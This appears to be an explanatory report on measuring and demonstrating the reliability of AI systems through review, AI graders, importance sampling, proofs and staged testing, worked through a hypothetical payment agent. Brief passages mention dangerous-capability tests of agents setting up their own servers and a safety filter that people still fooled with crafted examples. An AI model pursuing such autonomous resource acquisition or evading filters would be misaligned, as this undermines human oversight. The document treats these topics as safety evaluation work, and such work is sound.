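*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the average number of code changes proposed per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The total number of proposed changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

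| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, while about nine times as many changes had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

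The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, which would fit Lijo's model if the code had become reliable enough. Or the faults may not have come to light yet, since He and colleagues note that reversals miss many defects and incidents. Telling these explanations apart would require auditing a sample of the unreviewed changes. A payment company should be slower than a software company to conclude that the review was unnecessary, because reversing a code change is much easier than recovering money from a stranger.

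Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts that run fleets of AI agents, that share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 42% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents expected to retain human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in a survey a month earlier. Both surveys used self-selected groups, so the increase may be exaggerated. Requiring a person to approve every change can lead reviewers to approve more changes without comment.

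### AI graders have blind spots too

A real grader may catch fewer failures than the 90% in the earlier example. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored the agent's test conversations, and an automatic gate decided whether each one passed. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

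The AI judge was better than the gate at noticing possible bugs. Its written notes described a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, mostly in how the agent handled a customer's confirmation of an order. These notes had no effect because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A company should therefore measure sensitivity at the point where the system would hold a payment.

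Combining several graders can raise sensitivity a lot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up. If five graders each wrongly flag a different 0.5% of a million payments, the expert has to read 25,000 correct payments, at a cost of $125,000.

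The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. The five kinds of remedy it tested, including extra votes and reworded prompts, did not make detection good enough to use. The doctors in the study it cites caught omissions about as often as other errors, so an expert may be most useful for checking what is missing. For the payment agent, that includes cases where it should have stopped to ask for approval and didn't.

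A grader's published accuracy can also depend on how common mistakes were in the test. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers confirmed 83.2% of the mistakes that an AI checker flagged in 60 published papers, although it found only 60% of the errors they planted in a separate test. The 83.2% is high partly because the papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each. If there were one mistake in 10,000 papers, the same checker would produce mostly false alarms. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three AI programs found more suspected lung cancers than human first readers did, but raised 30 to 70 times as many false alarms. A buyer should ask the supplier how many failures the grader misses, and how many false alarms it raises per 10,000 outputs when failures are as rare as they are in the buyer's own outputs.

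### Four ways to use the expert's time

The payment company has four main options for reviewing live payments. The table compares them at four nines. It assumes the expert catches every failure among the payments she reads. The screening model scores each payment for risk, using signs such as a new supplier or an unusual amount, and costs almost nothing to run. The AI grader compares each payment with its invoice and costs one cent a payment.

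| What the expert reads | Payments read | Yearly cost | Failures found | Cost per failure found | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | 100 | $50,000 | Only what the expert overlooks |
| A random 1% | 10,000 | $50,000 | 1 | $50,000 | 99% of failures |
| The riskiest 2%, chosen by a screening model | 20,000 | $100,000 | 80 | $1,250 | Failures on payments that look routine |
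| Payments that an AI grader marks as wrong | 5,090 | $35,450 | 90 | $394 | Failures the grader can't recognise |

Only the AI grader saves more than it costs, preventing $45,000 in losses for $35,450. At five nines it would cost almost as much, because nearly all the flags are false alarms, but it would save only $4,500. The grader would also lose money if it caught only 20% of failures, because the cost per failure found would rise to about $1,750.

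The expert may also do better on flagged payments than on random ones, because about one in 57 flagged payments is wrong, compared with one in 10,000 random ones. But radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancer was about as rare as one in 57, so the company should add known wrong payments to those the expert reviews.

A screening model lets the company choose how many payments to read. Suppose the riskiest 10% of payments contain 95 of the 100 failures. Reading those instead of the riskiest 2% costs another $400,000 and finds 15 more failures, at about $27,000 each. Breast screening involves the same trade-off. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled studies of a program that scores mammograms, and found that a higher threshold cut false positives from 71.83% to 10.77% but raised false negatives from 0.02% to 0.12%.

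Whichever filter the company picks, it should keep having the expert read a random sample of the payments that the filter lets through. If the expert reads 3,000 a year, for $15,000, and finds nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged payments are wrong. Nearly 1,000 failures a year could still be hidden, so the sample can't confirm four nines, but it can reveal a large new fault. Suppose the agent starts to misread a common invoice format and the grader misses it, adding one wrong payment in every 1,000. That fault would cost $500,000 a year if it continued, but the expert should come across an example within about four months.

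*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the value of also reviewing cases that an AI has not flagged. It simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, using AI that could not detect some types of error. Combining flags with ordinary review brought 25 jurisdictions to the target when the AI flagged 60% of the errors of detectable types, compared with 21 when the AI flagged all of them but only flagged cases were reviewed.

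Planted failures can measure the filter's sensitivity, which the random sample is too small to do. Evans and colleagues suggest their method of planting known cases as a routine check on radiologists. If the payment company plants 100 wrong payments, blocked so that no money leaves, and the system catches 90, its sensitivity to failures of that kind is probably between 83% and 95%. Planted failures can include only mistakes that somebody has thought of. The random sample can also find mistakes that nobody expected, and the company should use those to retrain the filter, which would otherwise learn only from failures like the ones it already catches.

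## Ways to show a low failure rate with fewer tests

To use fewer than 3/p clean tests, a tester has to know something about the system besides its outputs, such as which inputs cause trouble, which part can't fail or which steps lead to a failure. If that knowledge is wrong, the claimed failure rate may be wrong too, however many tests the system passes.

If a method cuts the number of tests needed by a factor of k, the original number of tests can support a limit on the failure rate that is k times lower, which is log₁₀ k more nines. A tenfold cut adds one nine, and a twofold cut adds about 0.3.

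### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, then reweighting the results to estimate the true failure rate. Suppose 2% of payment requests involve a change of bank details, and the company suspects that these requests cause most of the agent's mistakes. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 200 of them, so the company makes them half of the sample.

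To correct for this, it multiplies each failure by a weight, the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ),

where n is the number of tests, f(zᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities of input zᵢ in use and in the tests. A failure on a change of bank details has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and a failure on any other request has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 45 of the bank-details tests fail and no others do, the estimate is 45 × 0.04/10,000, or 0.018%. A random sample of the same size would have produced about two failures, too few for a useful estimate.

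Because of the weights, a single failure on an ordinary request would count as much as 49 failures on bank details and would double the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this weakness under-coverage.

According to that 2026 paper, the estimate can collapse if the tests rarely include some of the inputs on which the system fails, because the weights on those failures become enormous. This can happen even when the tester sees plenty of failures of other kinds. Scattered failures also limit the saving. If a tenth of the agent's mistakes are spread thinly over ordinary requests, no choice of tests can reduce the number needed more than about tenfold, because the tester still has to measure that tenth by sampling more or less at random.

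Importance sampling helps much less when the company wants a test run with no failures. Suppose it runs 30,000 tests, half of them on bank details, and none fails. The 15,000 ordinary requests show only that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 5,000 of those, which isn't enough for four nines. The company has to run nearly twice as many ordinary requests or assume that they are safer than the tests have shown.

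### Learning where a model fails

The cross-entropy method replaces the company's guess about bank details with a search. Kim and colleagues used it in their arithmetic experiment, where each type of problem was a template whose blanks for names and numbers could be filled in about 100,000 ways.

1. Give every value of every blank the same probability.
2. Draw between 500 and 100,000 problems, run the model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
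3. For each blank, calculate how often each value appears among the failures. Use the weights above, so that a value doesn't look dangerous merely because the tester chose it often.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares and return to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
5. Mix in some of the original equal-probability sampling, between 10% and 50%, and estimate the failure rate with the reweighted formula. With 10% mixed in, no failure can have a weight above ten.

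The researchers tried this on three small models. The table gives some of their results with the largest number of votes per answer, which was 16 or 24.

| Model and problem | Failure rate | Saving in tests | Nines saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156-fold | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fruit harvest | 0.31% | 17-fold | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, length of a fish | 0.061% | 16-fold | 1.2 |
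| gpt-oss-20b, juggling balls | 0.034% | 4.5-fold | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 2.6% | None | 0 |

Across all 17 combinations of model and problem at this setting, the method reduced the number of tests needed by a median factor of 4.6, or about two thirds of a nine. The reduction was between 2.6-fold and 17-fold for twelve combinations and less than twofold for four. On the popcorn problem, Gemini's failures were spread over many different values, so there was little pattern for the method to learn.

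Even a strong pattern in a model's failures may not greatly reduce the number of tests needed. On the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, yet the reduction was only 4.5-fold. The other 18% of failures may explain this, since they would limit the reduction to between five- and sixfold if they were scattered.

Gemini's saving on the harvest problem was 156-fold with 16 votes because its failures were so concentrated. The published measures of concentration imply that nearly all of them involved multiplying 35 by 43, which only one version of the problem in 540 requires. With 4 votes, the saving was just 1.06-fold. The extra votes had removed the random errors and left the systematic one, which was easy to find.

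The payment company's agent runs once per request, so its failures would probably be more scattered and the saving smaller. Kim and colleagues expect the same of any system without voting. They also count a vote of 16 answers as one inference, so the number of model runs was up to 16 times their inference count, with or without importance sampling.

A team that found a fault as narrow as 35 × 43 would do better to repair it than to measure it precisely. After the repair, the remaining failures would be harder to find, and the old sampling probabilities would be little use.

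The experiment makes the savings look easier to obtain than they are. Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew from those instead of running the models again, so an error that a model makes once in 1,000 attempts at a problem would usually be missing. They also knew the true failure rate of the stored answers, so they could report savings only for settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained that rate about 99% of the time, and pick the most efficient of those. A company that doesn't know its agent's failure rate can't choose its settings this way.

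The researchers also excluded nine combinations in which a model made no errors on any of about 100,000 problems. Reducing the number of tests would help most in these cases, because they are the most reliable. But the method updates its sampling probabilities only after a round that produces failures, and without them the tester is back to random testing. At five nines, finding the first failure takes 100,000 tests on average.

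Other researchers deliberately produce failures by sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then reweight its answers. This can estimate how often one prompt leads to a harmful answer, but a company also needs to know how often each kind of prompt occurs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing methods of this kind for giving estimates without any guarantee of accuracy, which is a concern for an auditor who needs a firm limit on the failure rate.

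### Proving part of the system correct

A proof can remove the need to test some inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that receives numbers, most of them below 50. The monitor correctly answers "safe" for every number below 50. For larger numbers, which make up a share w = 0.0057 of its inputs, it applies a condition too complicated for automatic reasoning. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, can prove in one step that the monitor never fails on a number below 50, so the tester only has to test the larger ones.

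If a proof covers all inputs except a share w, the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate on the rest, so showing an overall rate below p takes 3w/p clean tests instead of 3/p. For the monitor, showing four nines takes 171 tests instead of 30,000, a reduction equivalent to 2.2 nines. Showing two nines takes no tests, because the overall failure rate would be 0.57% even if the monitor failed on every larger number.

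Ray and Thakkar derived this saving mathematically, but their experiments with a tool that combines proof and sampling had mixed results. In the best case, the tool needed about 520 runs to decide whether a program's rate was above or below a threshold, however close the two were. Random testing had still not decided after 200,000 runs when the rate was within 0.05 percentage points of the threshold. But on 126 programs from a software-verification competition, random testing gave the tighter result on 62 and the combined tool on 64. The researchers had started with 601 programs and dropped 86 that had no varying inputs and 389 that used unsupported features, crashed or took too long.

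The calculation also assumes that the tester knows w. If the company believes that 0.57% of inputs fall outside the proof and the true share is twice that, it needs twice as many tests.

The greater obstacle for AI is that a proof needs a formal statement of correct behaviour, precise enough for a program to check. "The list is in ascending order" is precise enough, but "the summary is fair" and "this is the payment that the supplier meant to request" are not. So it is usually easier to prove things about the ordinary software around an AI model than about the model's own judgement.

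Suppose ordinary software pays every invoice that matches an approved order in supplier, account and amount, and sends the other 5% to the agent. If engineers prove that the software pays nothing else, the agent has to show 1.3 fewer nines of reliability. The company then needs 1,500 tests of the agent instead of 30,000, and the cost of testing falls from $165,000 to $8,250. The proof doesn't show that the approved orders were right, so the company needs other evidence for that.

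### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

Proving software correct used to be too expensive for most companies. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to the need for people to write the proofs by hand. By late 2026, AI agents could write many of these proofs very cheaply.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes agents that proved every theorem in a public benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, accepted all the proofs. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems about encryption code, in 125,000 lines of proof. The estimated cost was a few dollars per line of encryption code, though it varied a lot between algorithms and models.

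Larger projects have become practical too. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents took six weeks to move CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, from an older proof checker to Lean. The original files contain about 149,000 lines.

At $3 a line, verifying a 10,000-line payment program would cost $30,000, less than a fifth of the price of the agent's four-nines test campaign. This cost depends mainly on the program's size and difficulty and, unlike the cost of testing, doesn't rise with the number of nines.

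Writing the right statement to prove is still difficult. The VeriContest benchmark supplied the statements, and the researchers don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' software, where someone has to write the statements from scratch. *CompCert4Lean* warns that Lean can accept a valid proof of a wrongly translated statement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues that AI is removing the cost of writing specifications as well as proofs, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal rule means what the company intended. Reading one page of rules takes far less time than grading 30,000 payments, but a mistake in the rules can affect every payment they cover.

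### Testing in stages

If a failure requires several unlikely events in a row, a tester can measure the probability of each event separately. AI developers do this to test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers. In these tests, the agent's success counts as the failure. Testers divide the task into milestones, set up the situation just before each one and run the agent from there.

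*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a record in which an agent tried each of four milestones ten times and never succeeded. With 97.5% confidence, its chance of passing all four in a single run is below about 1 in 16,600. Testers would need about 61,000 runs of the whole task, all without a success, to show the same limit. Using 40 short runs instead reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 1,500, or 3.2 nines.

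An agent in real use may attempt a task many times, and the risk then depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the same record can cover if the chance of completing the task must stay below 1%. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt.

- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record covers 169 attempts. The agent has to pass all four milestones without a failure in between, so doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk.
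- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record covers only 10 attempts. The agent can retry each milestone until it succeeds, and doubling the number of attempts can multiply the risk by up to 16.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. In both cases, though, another nine multiplies the number of runs by about 1.8 when there are four milestones, compared with a factor of ten in black-box testing.

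The payment company could use the same idea for its safeguards. Suppose a payment reaches a stranger only if the agent picks the wrong account, a software check accepts it and the bank's name check misses the mistake. If each stage passed 22 tests without a failure, the company could claim four nines with 95% confidence. At $5.50 a test, those 66 tests would cost $363 instead of $165,000.

So few tests are enough because the claim rests almost entirely on the assumption that each safeguard is no more likely to fail in real use than in its tests, whatever has happened at the earlier stages. A forged invoice with a plausible name might get past all three safeguards. If such invoices make up 0.1% of requests, the agent has at most three nines, and 66 tests would probably miss them. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance of a shared weakness like this, it can't be more than 90% sure of four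 nines, however many stage tests it runs.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption but don't test it. They also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and they leave out the cost of preparing the starting situations. Earlier research they cite found that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

When a failure has no natural milestones, a tester can create them by scoring how close each run came to failing. *SCARCE* (2026) gives an example in which simple random testing needs 10 million samples to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while a method that works through successively rarer levels needs about 100,000, or 20,000 per level. Each further nine then adds another level instead of multiplying the number of samples by ten. But an expert usually has to design the score, and there is no obvious scale for how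 close a conversation came to breaking a safety rule. *SCARCE* tries to learn a score from data.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a language model's internal activity to find rare failures. While the model is writing many answers, the method shifts effort towards the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the failure. It improved on random sampling in the paper's safety tests and doesn't require training a second model. A company that rents a model and sees only its outputs can't use this method.

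### Faster tests and more machines

A system that receives few inputs per hour needs fewer tests to show a given failure rate per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take, on average, to find one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in real use | Average test time to one failure |
|---|---|
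| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This approach saves time by running tests much faster than real use. That isn't possible for flight controls, which already handle about ten inputs a second or more, and Butler and Finelli warn that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. Checking whether each answer is right can also make a test slower than real use.

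If each run of the payment agent takes two minutes and the company runs 1,000 at once, 30,000 tests finish in an hour. The expert then needs 2,500 hours to grade the results, which is more than a year of full-time work.

Running tests in parallel saves time but not money, and it is becoming easier to arrange. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. A tester with a constant share of that capacity could run 4.6 times as many tests in the same time, enough to show about 0.7 more nines of reliability.

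### How far falling prices help

The price of computing has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

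If computing were the only cost of testing, a 13-fold annual fall in price would let the same budget test for 1.1 more nines each year. The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later, so the gain shrinks from 1.9 nines a year to 0.7. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would add 0.7 to 1 nine a year. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

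These figures describe the cheapest model that can reach a given score, which is often a new one. A company has to switch to that model to get the lower price, and its test results from the old model don't apply to the new one. If the company always uses the strongest model available, its cost per test may not fall.

For the payment agent, even free computing would save very little:

| | Computing per test | Expert per test | 30,000 tests |
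|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $0.50 | $5.00 | $165,000 |
| After a 13-fold fall | $0.04 | $5.00 | $151,000 |
| If computing were free | $0 | $5.00 | $150,000 |

Neither an expert's pay nor the time needed to compare a payment with an invoice falls 13-fold a year. An AI grader would be cheaper, but the company would need an expert to show that the grader rarely misses a failure. The lower prices help much more when a program can grade the runs. A 13-fold fall would cut the $3 million bill for 30,000 runs of a long technical job to about $233,000.

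Lower prices also help when the company tests a new model on requests that an expert has already graded. The computing cost of repeating 30,000 tests would fall from $15,000 to about $1,200.

Realistic test cases don't get cheaper at that pace either. Showing five nines takes 300,000 different requests, which is nearly four months of the company's payments. Six nines takes 3 million, or three years' worth, and by then suppliers, invoice formats and methods of fraud will have changed. An AI model can generate millions of invoices for almost nothing, but someone has to check that they match the operational profile, including the rare kinds of request on which the agent is most likely to fail.

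## Requirements that no testing budget can demonstrate

Aircraft makers work to failure rates far below anything the payment company would test for. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner makers, defines a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, which is nine nines per hour.

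A limit of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Regulators originally aimed for no more than one catastrophic system failure in 10 million flight hours, then divided that allowance among roughly 100 things that could go wrong, which left one in a billion for each. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

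Butler and Finelli assumed a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, so a system that just meets it fails on average once every 10 billion hours. They calculated how much sooner the first failure would come if several copies were tested at once.

| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
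| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought a project could rarely afford more than ten copies because fault-tolerant computers were so expensive. Even the test time in the last row is optimistic, since a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence requires 30 billion hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 copies about 340 years.

Voting among backup versions doesn't avoid the problem, because the joint failure rate of every pair has to be below the limit for the whole system. Showing that a pair meets this limit takes as long as showing that a single program does. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove that versions fail independently but can never establish it at this level of reliability.

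### What experts know in advance

Littlewood and Strigini asked whether prior knowledge could make up for what testing cannot show. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's initial belief with the test results. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge, the calculation is the same one Littlewood and Wright used for tests without failures. By that calculation, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about a 0.1% chance of running for a million more without failing.

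Suppose instead that an observer watches the same 1,000 hours and then gives the program an even chance of lasting a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the observer must already have put that chance at 45.8% before the test in one of their solutions, and at 49.9% in another. The test added almost nothing, so nearly all of the observer's confidence must have come from something else.

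Confidence that a program is ultra-reliable might come from the developer's record. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable program in all n of its past uses, and the observer starts from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Reaching 99.9% takes 998 successes, and each of those programs would need an enormous amount of use before anyone could call it a success. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by a committee of US experts, likewise finds that good process is too weakly linked to good software to count as evidence of dependability. Even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

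A developer can also improve a trusted product in small steps. This works for some machines, where engineers can replace a weak part with one they have shown to be stronger. But a software repair can add a fault, and Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large, old systems the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. They expected combining several kinds of evidence to support slightly stronger claims, but not to bring ultra-high reliability much closer.

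Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt then concerned the simulator and the program that judges the results. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for the older Sizewell B plant.

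They also pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could support a reliability claim, although other writers had often credited them with one. They thought it absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of reactor code and to a national air traffic control system.

### How aircraft software gets approved

Regulators approve aircraft software without measuring its failure rate. Engineers can calculate a hardware system's failure rate from those of its parts. For complex electronics and software, the FAA accepts development assurance instead, in which developers follow a planned process, check that the requirements are right and that the code meets them, and analyse how the systems affect each other. DO-178, the industry's software standard, requires developers to keep records linking each stage of this work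 to the next.

An earlier version of DO-178 explained that it set no numerical requirement for the probability of software errors because its drafters had examined the methods for estimating it and did not trust the results at the level required. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that aviation demanded a very low failure rate but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted a different and insufficient kind of evidence.

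The results have still been very good. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose down as designed, in response to one faulty sensor.

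The Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights by 2013, apparently without a critical failure of its flight controls (Xingyu Zhao, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, 2016). By the 3/p rule, that record shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 27 million flights. The true rate may well be one in a billion, but the record is too short to establish it.

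Such a record also comes too late to help with the original decision. Littlewood (2000) accepts in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the service records of recent airliners confirmed what their engineers had claimed beforehand. But equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, and the National Research Council committee attributes the failure to assumptions about the rocket's operation that no longer held.

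### Software simple enough to be perfect

Testing can demonstrate the reliability that some critical software needs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a set-up at Britain's defence research laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine takes under eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests that, if none fail, show a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence.

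A machine can try every possible input to a small enough program. Three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings have 134 million combinations, which the same machine would try in less than four hours. If a safety monitor has too many possible inputs to try them all, testers may still be able to try every input that should trigger a shutdown.

Ashmore also shows why a rough figure is better than none. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the backup at 1 in 100. Engineers who have no figure for the program often assume that it practically never fails, which makes C look like the weak point. But if the program fails at a rate of 1 in 100, and its failures are independent of the backup's, both fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as C. The engineers would then be spending money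 on C that would be better spent on the program or its backup.

The method needs correct requirements, test inputs that match real use, and a program that can check the answers. Ashmore concedes that it is barely plausible for software that runs continuously, where making the same claim per hour would take 4.61 million hours of testing. The method is even less suited to a language model, because nobody could try every possible page of text.

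Another approach is to estimate the probability that a program has no faults, instead of its failure rate. Zhao calls software perfect if it will never fail in its operating environment. For an assessor to be 99% confident that a system will survive 100 demands, its failure rate must be no more than about 1 in 10,000 per demand. For 10,000 demands, the rate must be no more than about one in a million. But someone who is 99% sure that a program is perfect can be 99% sure that it will survive any number of demands.

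A claim of perfection is believable for a program that compares one sensor reading with a threshold. It also describes what aviation's development work achieves better than a claimed failure rate does. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that finding bugs and proving their absence is evidence that software may be perfect, but little evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. It is hard, however, to justify 99% confidence that a program is perfect. They complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

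Littlewood combines the two kinds of claim when a complex system has a simple backup. At Sizewell B, the main shutdown system had 100,000 lines of code and the backup was hard-wired. The main system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts decided that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, which was enough once engineers had re-examined the safety of the whole plant.

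For a pair like this, Littlewood makes the pessimistic assumption that a backup with any fault at all will fail whenever the main system does. The chance that both fail on a demand is then

(failure rate of the main system) × (probability that the backup is imperfect).

If a main system fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup is 99% likely to be perfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is one in a million. This calculation assumes that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault. That is easier to believe than the assumption that two complex programs fail independently, because a difficult input can make both programs fail but can't put a fault into the backup.

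### Tests have to outnumber uses

The number of tests that a high-stakes system needs depends on how much people will use it. If it fails at rate p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about Np when that is small. To keep this chance below q, the failure rate has to be below about q/N. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 3/p clean tests, so the number of tests is

n ≈ 3N/q.

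The company therefore needs 3/q tests without a failure for every future use, where q is the chance of any failure that it will tolerate. That is 30 tests per use if it tolerates a 10% chance, 300 at 1%, and 3,000 at 0.1%.

Under Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian formula, an observer with no prior knowledge has to see about 99N clean tests to be 99% sure that the next N uses will all be clean. That is a third of the 300N above, because the Bayesian method averages over the possible failure rates, while the 3/p rule allows for a lucky run of tests. Under either method, a tester who knows nothing else about the system has to run it far more often than its users will.

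In this invented example, an AI system takes 10 billion actions in a year, and its owner will accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe that year.

- The system may fail at most once in a trillion actions, which is 12 nines.
- Demonstrating this takes 3 trillion clean tests, as many as the system's actions over 300 years.
- If an expert spends five minutes on each test, grading takes 250 billion hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 125 million person-years.
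- At the payment company's $5.50 a test, the bill is $16.5 trillion.

Better testing methods don't change the conclusion. The best saving that Kim and colleagues found with importance sampling, 156-fold, would still leave 19 billion tests and a bill of more than $100 billion. If a program could grade the tests for free, the computing for all 3 trillion would still cost $1.5 trillion. Computing prices might fall 13-fold a year for three years, which would bring that cost below $700 million. But the owner would still need 3 trillion realistic test cases and has only 10 billion real ones a year to draw on. The owner would also need a grader that almost never misses a catastrophe, and somebody would have to demonstrate the grader's reliability too.

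Nor does a clean first year settle the matter. By the Bayesian formula, it gives only even odds of a clean second year.

### Does high-stakes AI need so many nines?

The case for such levels of reliability starts from irreversible harm. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can notice mistakes and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, one bad decision may do damage that retraining cannot undo. Wide use lowers the permitted failure rate, q/N, because a popular model may act billions of times.

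In an early attempt to train for this situation, in 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues built a filter to stop a language model from continuing stories in ways that got somebody hurt. They trained it on examples that people had written to fool it. Afterwards, people took about twice as long to find new examples that fooled it, but they still found them.

The argument is convincing about irreversible actions, but those may be a small share of a system's actions. If only one in a million of the 10 billion actions could cause a catastrophe, N falls to 10,000 and the number of tests to 3 million. These tests would cost $16.5 million at $5.50 each. The owner has to know which actions could cause a catastrophe and prevent the system from doing comparable harm through the others.

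David Dalrymple and colleagues argued in 2024 for getting guarantees from proofs instead of tests. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the AI's actions will satisfy that statement. A sound proof would cover any number of uses. But as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Bridge builders allow for this by making the bridge stronger than their model requires, but software has no obvious equivalent. And if someone finds an error in a proof, the true failure rate could be anything.

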